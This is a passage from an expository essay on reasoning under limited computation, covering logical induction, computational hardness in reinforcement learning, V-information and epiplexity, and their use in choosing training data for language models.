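Both examples are awkward for strong Bayesianism, because its ideal reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes and so never learns anything by calculating. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. The rules of probability require P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

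This makes the ideal a harsh standard. Someone who gives each possible digit of π a probability of 0.1 has a logarithmic loss of 3.32 bits per digit, while the ideal reasoner has none. On the strong view, all of that loss is a fault in the person, even if they have no computer and could not have done better.

A Bayesian could treat the digit as a hidden quantity, give each value a probability of 0.1, and update when a computer prints the answer. This works well for a single digit, but the probabilities are inconsistent with the agent's knowledge of the definition of π, which already determines the digit. The agent then needs a rule for which implications it may ignore. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the inequality only after the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this leaves open what to believe before the proof.

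I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thought alone, and applied the idea to computer chess. For example, a program might give White a 60% chance of winning, search two moves further ahead, and lower the figure to 30% without observing anything new. The term describes such changes but does not specify what the probabilities should be. Radical probabilism also permits these changes, with few restrictions.

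### Logical induction

In an ordinary Dutch book argument, a bookmaker can exploit any inconsistency in an agent's beliefs, even one that would take a trillion years to find. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the argument to bookmakers that can work out their bets in polynomial time.

The reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. If a statement has probability 0.30, traders can buy or sell a share in it for 0.30, and the share pays 1 if the statement is true. Each trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, while a separate program slowly prints theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

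Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.30 for larger and larger n. A trader that always sells this share receives 0.30 each time and pays out 1 about one time in ten, so it gains 0.20 per share on average. Its gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 0.30. If no fast rule predicts the digits better than guessing, the price must approach 0.10.

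Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices. In outline:

1. Each day, the algorithm considers a growing list of traders. Each one submits a rule for how many shares it would buy or sell at any possible prices. A small change in price may cause only a small change in the trade.
2. The algorithm gives each trader a limited budget and adds their orders together.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined traders can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

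The same criterion implies many other properties. A logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit. It also learns patterns before it can prove each case. For example, if a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the inductor comes to expect this even of runs that would take far too long to carry out. Similarly, it learns that two statements exclude each other before it can tell which is true. It has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and it trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones. Given enough time to compute, it predicts at least as well as Solomonoff's universal prior.

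These guarantees are about the long run, and the bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. One could change a logical inductor's prices in any way for the first million days, and it would still meet the criterion. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about, which a real agent must do. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

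The result supports part of the Bayesian argument, since resistance to exploitation still leads to beliefs that resemble probabilities. But those beliefs may be inconsistent on any given day, and a logical inductor does not update them by Bayes' theorem, so it is hard to describe as an imperfect copy of the Bayesian ideal.

### Enough data but not enough time

Limited computation also affects what an agent can learn from observations. Suppose a machine sets 1,000 switches at random every minute. A lamp then lights if an odd number of the switches in a secret group are on, but 10% of the time it does the opposite. The agent's task is to find out which switches are in the group.

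Each observation carries at most 0.53 bit about the group, so the agent needs at least about 1,900 observations. With 2,500, the data almost certainly identify the group, because the true one predicts the lamp correctly about 90% of the time and no other group is right more than about 86% of the time. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, and nobody knows a fast way to find the right one. If the lamp had no errors, the agent could easily find the group by solving a system of linear equations. The assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the noisy version is called Learning Parities with Noise.

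*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) uses this assumption to compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning. It studies block Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives a complex observation, such as an image, that only one hidden state could have produced. The observation therefore contains all the information about the state, but extracting it may take a lot of computation. In the supervised version, the learner is given labeled observations and has to learn to predict the labels. A reinforcement learning agent instead has to learn how to reach the different states through its own actions.

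Golowich and colleagues construct a class of block Markov decision processes in which exploration is computationally harder than the matching prediction problem. Observations along an agent's path depend on one another, unlike the independent examples in the noisy-parity problem, so the proof uses a new robustness property of the noisy-parity assumption. Golowich and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can learn to earn reward in every block Markov decision process, even if it can call a subroutine that solves the prediction problem instantly. This implies that reinforcement learning cannot always rely on supervised learning for all the difficult computation, even though supervised learning with neural networks often works well in practice.

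Another gap between having enough data and being able to use it appears when the values of states have a simple form. Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows a short list of features for each state and action, and that the value under the best policy is a weighted sum of those features, with weights the agent has to learn. A polynomial number of samples is enough to learn to act well, but no randomised algorithm can do so in polynomial time unless such algorithms can also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This holds even if there are only a few actions and each always has the same effect in a given state. Linear regression, the corresponding supervised problem, needs only polynomially many samples and polynomial time.

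The main idea is to hide the solution of a logical formula in the weights. Suppose a formula has exactly one solution: x true, y false and z true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the number of variables that a given assignment gets wrong is

(1 − x) + y + (1 − z) = 2 − x + y − z.

This is a weighted sum of x, y and z, and the signs of the weights give the solution. In the game, the agent starts with some assignment. Whenever a clause is false, the agent may flip one of its three variables. At least one of them must be wrong, so some flip always brings the agent closer to the solution. The value of a position depends only on how many steps the agent has taken and how many variables are still wrong. The full proof uses products of variables as features and makes the reward negligible anywhere except at the solution, so learning to earn the reward requires solving the formula.

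Kane and colleagues also proved a quasi-polynomial lower bound under a randomised version of the exponential time hypothesis. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) raised this bound to one exponential in the number of features and the length of an episode. Like the results for planning, these are worst-case results, and the environments in the proofs are artificial. They show that a regret bound that ignores computation can imply faster learning than any real machine could achieve.

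One-way functions also limit practical versions of Solomonoff's prior. Restricting the prior to programs that run quickly makes it computable, but *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that its probabilities can be calculated efficiently, roughly speaking, only if one-way functions do not exist. Without such functions, an efficient learner could predict any sequence that a fast process generates, and there would be no secure encryption.

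### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the predictions an observer is able to make. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the observer. Each rule f turns an observation x into a probability for each possible value of Y. The smallest average loss that the observer can achieve is

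H_V(Y ∣ X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y ∣ X)],

and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer that sees nothing. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y ∣ X).

If V contains every possible rule, V-information is ordinary mutual information. The definition requires that the observer can always ignore X, so V-information is never negative.

Suppose two lamps hang outside the doors in the tiger problem, each red or green at random. The tiger is on the left if the colours match and on the right if they differ, so the lamps carry 1 bit of mutual information about the tiger. An observer that can only add up a score for each lamp and convert the total into a probability cannot use that bit. Neither colour alone is evidence of where the tiger is, so the observer's best prediction is 0.5 and its V-information is 0 bits. If someone compares the colours and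 tells the same observer whether they match, its V-information rises to 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more clearly that processing creates no new information but makes existing information more usable. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which stays at 1 bit throughout. V-information is a different quantity, and it can rise only when the processing does something the observer could not do itself. Let t be the processing step and f the rule the observer applies to its result. If V also contains the rule "apply t, then f", the observer could have made the same prediction from the raw data, so the processing adds nothing.

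V-information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information, which is symmetric. If h is a one-way function and V contains only rules that are fast to compute, x carries far more usable information about h(x) than h(x) carries about x.

V-information is easier to estimate from data than mutual information, provided V is not too rich. When V is a family of linear rules, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. For such a family, V-information is also proportional to R², which researchers used to test for beliefs inside neural networks. A high R² therefore shows that a linear formula can use the information in the activations, but the information may still be there when R² is low.

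### Epiplexity

V-information measures how well an observer can predict one particular quantity. Finzi and colleagues want to measure how much an observer can learn from a whole dataset. Let X be the dataset, and consider only programs P that can calculate and sample from a probability distribution over datasets within a time limit T. Let P\* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P\* is the dataset's epiplexity, S_T(X), and the average surprise that remains is its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity is a measure of structure, and time-bounded entropy a measure of apparent randomness.

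Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 85% of the time, and writing this bias into a program takes 10 bits. Including the bias saves only 3.9 bits over ten tosses, so the best program leaves it out. Over 1,000 tosses the saving grows to 390 bits, and the best program includes it. More data can therefore make the best program longer, which raises the epiplexity.

Three strings of a million bits show how the measures differ:

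| Data | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | low |
| 0 and 1 in turn, starting with either | 1 bit | about 1 bit | low |
| Pseudorandom bits from a 128-bit seed | at most 128 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | low |

A pseudorandom generator is deterministic, yet it can turn a 128-bit seed into a million bits that appear random. This does not conflict with the data processing inequality, because the output has no more mutual information with any other variable than the seed does.

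In AlphaZero, computation seems to create structure. The rules of chess are a short program, but nobody has time to use them to search the game to its end. A player with limited time needs many patterns, such as the values of pieces in different positions, and these take more bits to describe than the rules do.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with their length. This is a weak guarantee, and the proof does not identify such data. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

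### How to measure epiplexity, and what experiments found

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks. The simpler of their two estimates is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is low for random data, where the loss never falls, and for trivial data, where it falls at once. It is not a strict bound. The more rigorous method trains a student network on text that a teacher network generates and adds up the KL divergences between them. The simpler method usually gives a figure several times higher, but the two rank datasets in much the same way.

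One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, under each of three almost equally short rules. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the network learned quickly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30 it made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high.

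More computation can also reduce the structure a network has to learn. When a network had enough computing power to work through rule 54 one step at a time, the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly, because a short program was then enough. Networks with less power had to learn shortcuts, such as how moving patterns behave when they collide. Finzi and colleagues expect such a fall to be rare with natural data.

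The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games that listed the moves and then the final position, and others on games that listed the position first. Working out the moves from the position is harder than the reverse, and with enough computation the position-first order gave both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the position-first networks did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

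They also found that internet text had more epiplexity than chess games, and that small images had the least, with more than 99% of their information being random. They suggest this helps explain why training on text prepares a model for so many other tasks. The evidence is indirect, because text differs from images in many other ways.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the original paper, called the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and later accuracy, though from only five data points (p = 0.05). They then chose training data by its expected gain in epiplexity. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this gave an average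 accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% without selection. For a smaller model, the advantage over the existing method was only 0.1 percentage points.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports that networks trained on synthetic data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better afterwards, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and prediction error. Epiplexity was less useful for fine distinctions. In two of three searches for better data-generating programs, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one, but the final one led to better predictions.

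Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, argues that a dataset can contain a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task. Li built one dataset with a rich background pattern and few useful clues, and another with a simple background and many clues. A score meant to represent learned structure was always better for the dataset with the rich background, but the other dataset led to better task accuracy in two of three runs. The score was based on the network's lowest loss rather than on epiplexity, so a string of zeros would get the best possible score even though its epiplexity is close to zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Finzi and colleagues' estimates, but the argument applies to any measure that ignores the task. Finzi and colleagues accept that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at a particular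 task. Epiplexity, like mutual information, does not depend on reward.

Self-play does not always create structure that an agent can use. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models that invent problems, solve them and train on the results. Many such systems soon stop improving, and in one the model drifted towards trivial tasks such as returning its input unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that the problems must stay hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that they look like noise to it. They recommend increasing the model's capacity as it learns and bringing in information from outside.
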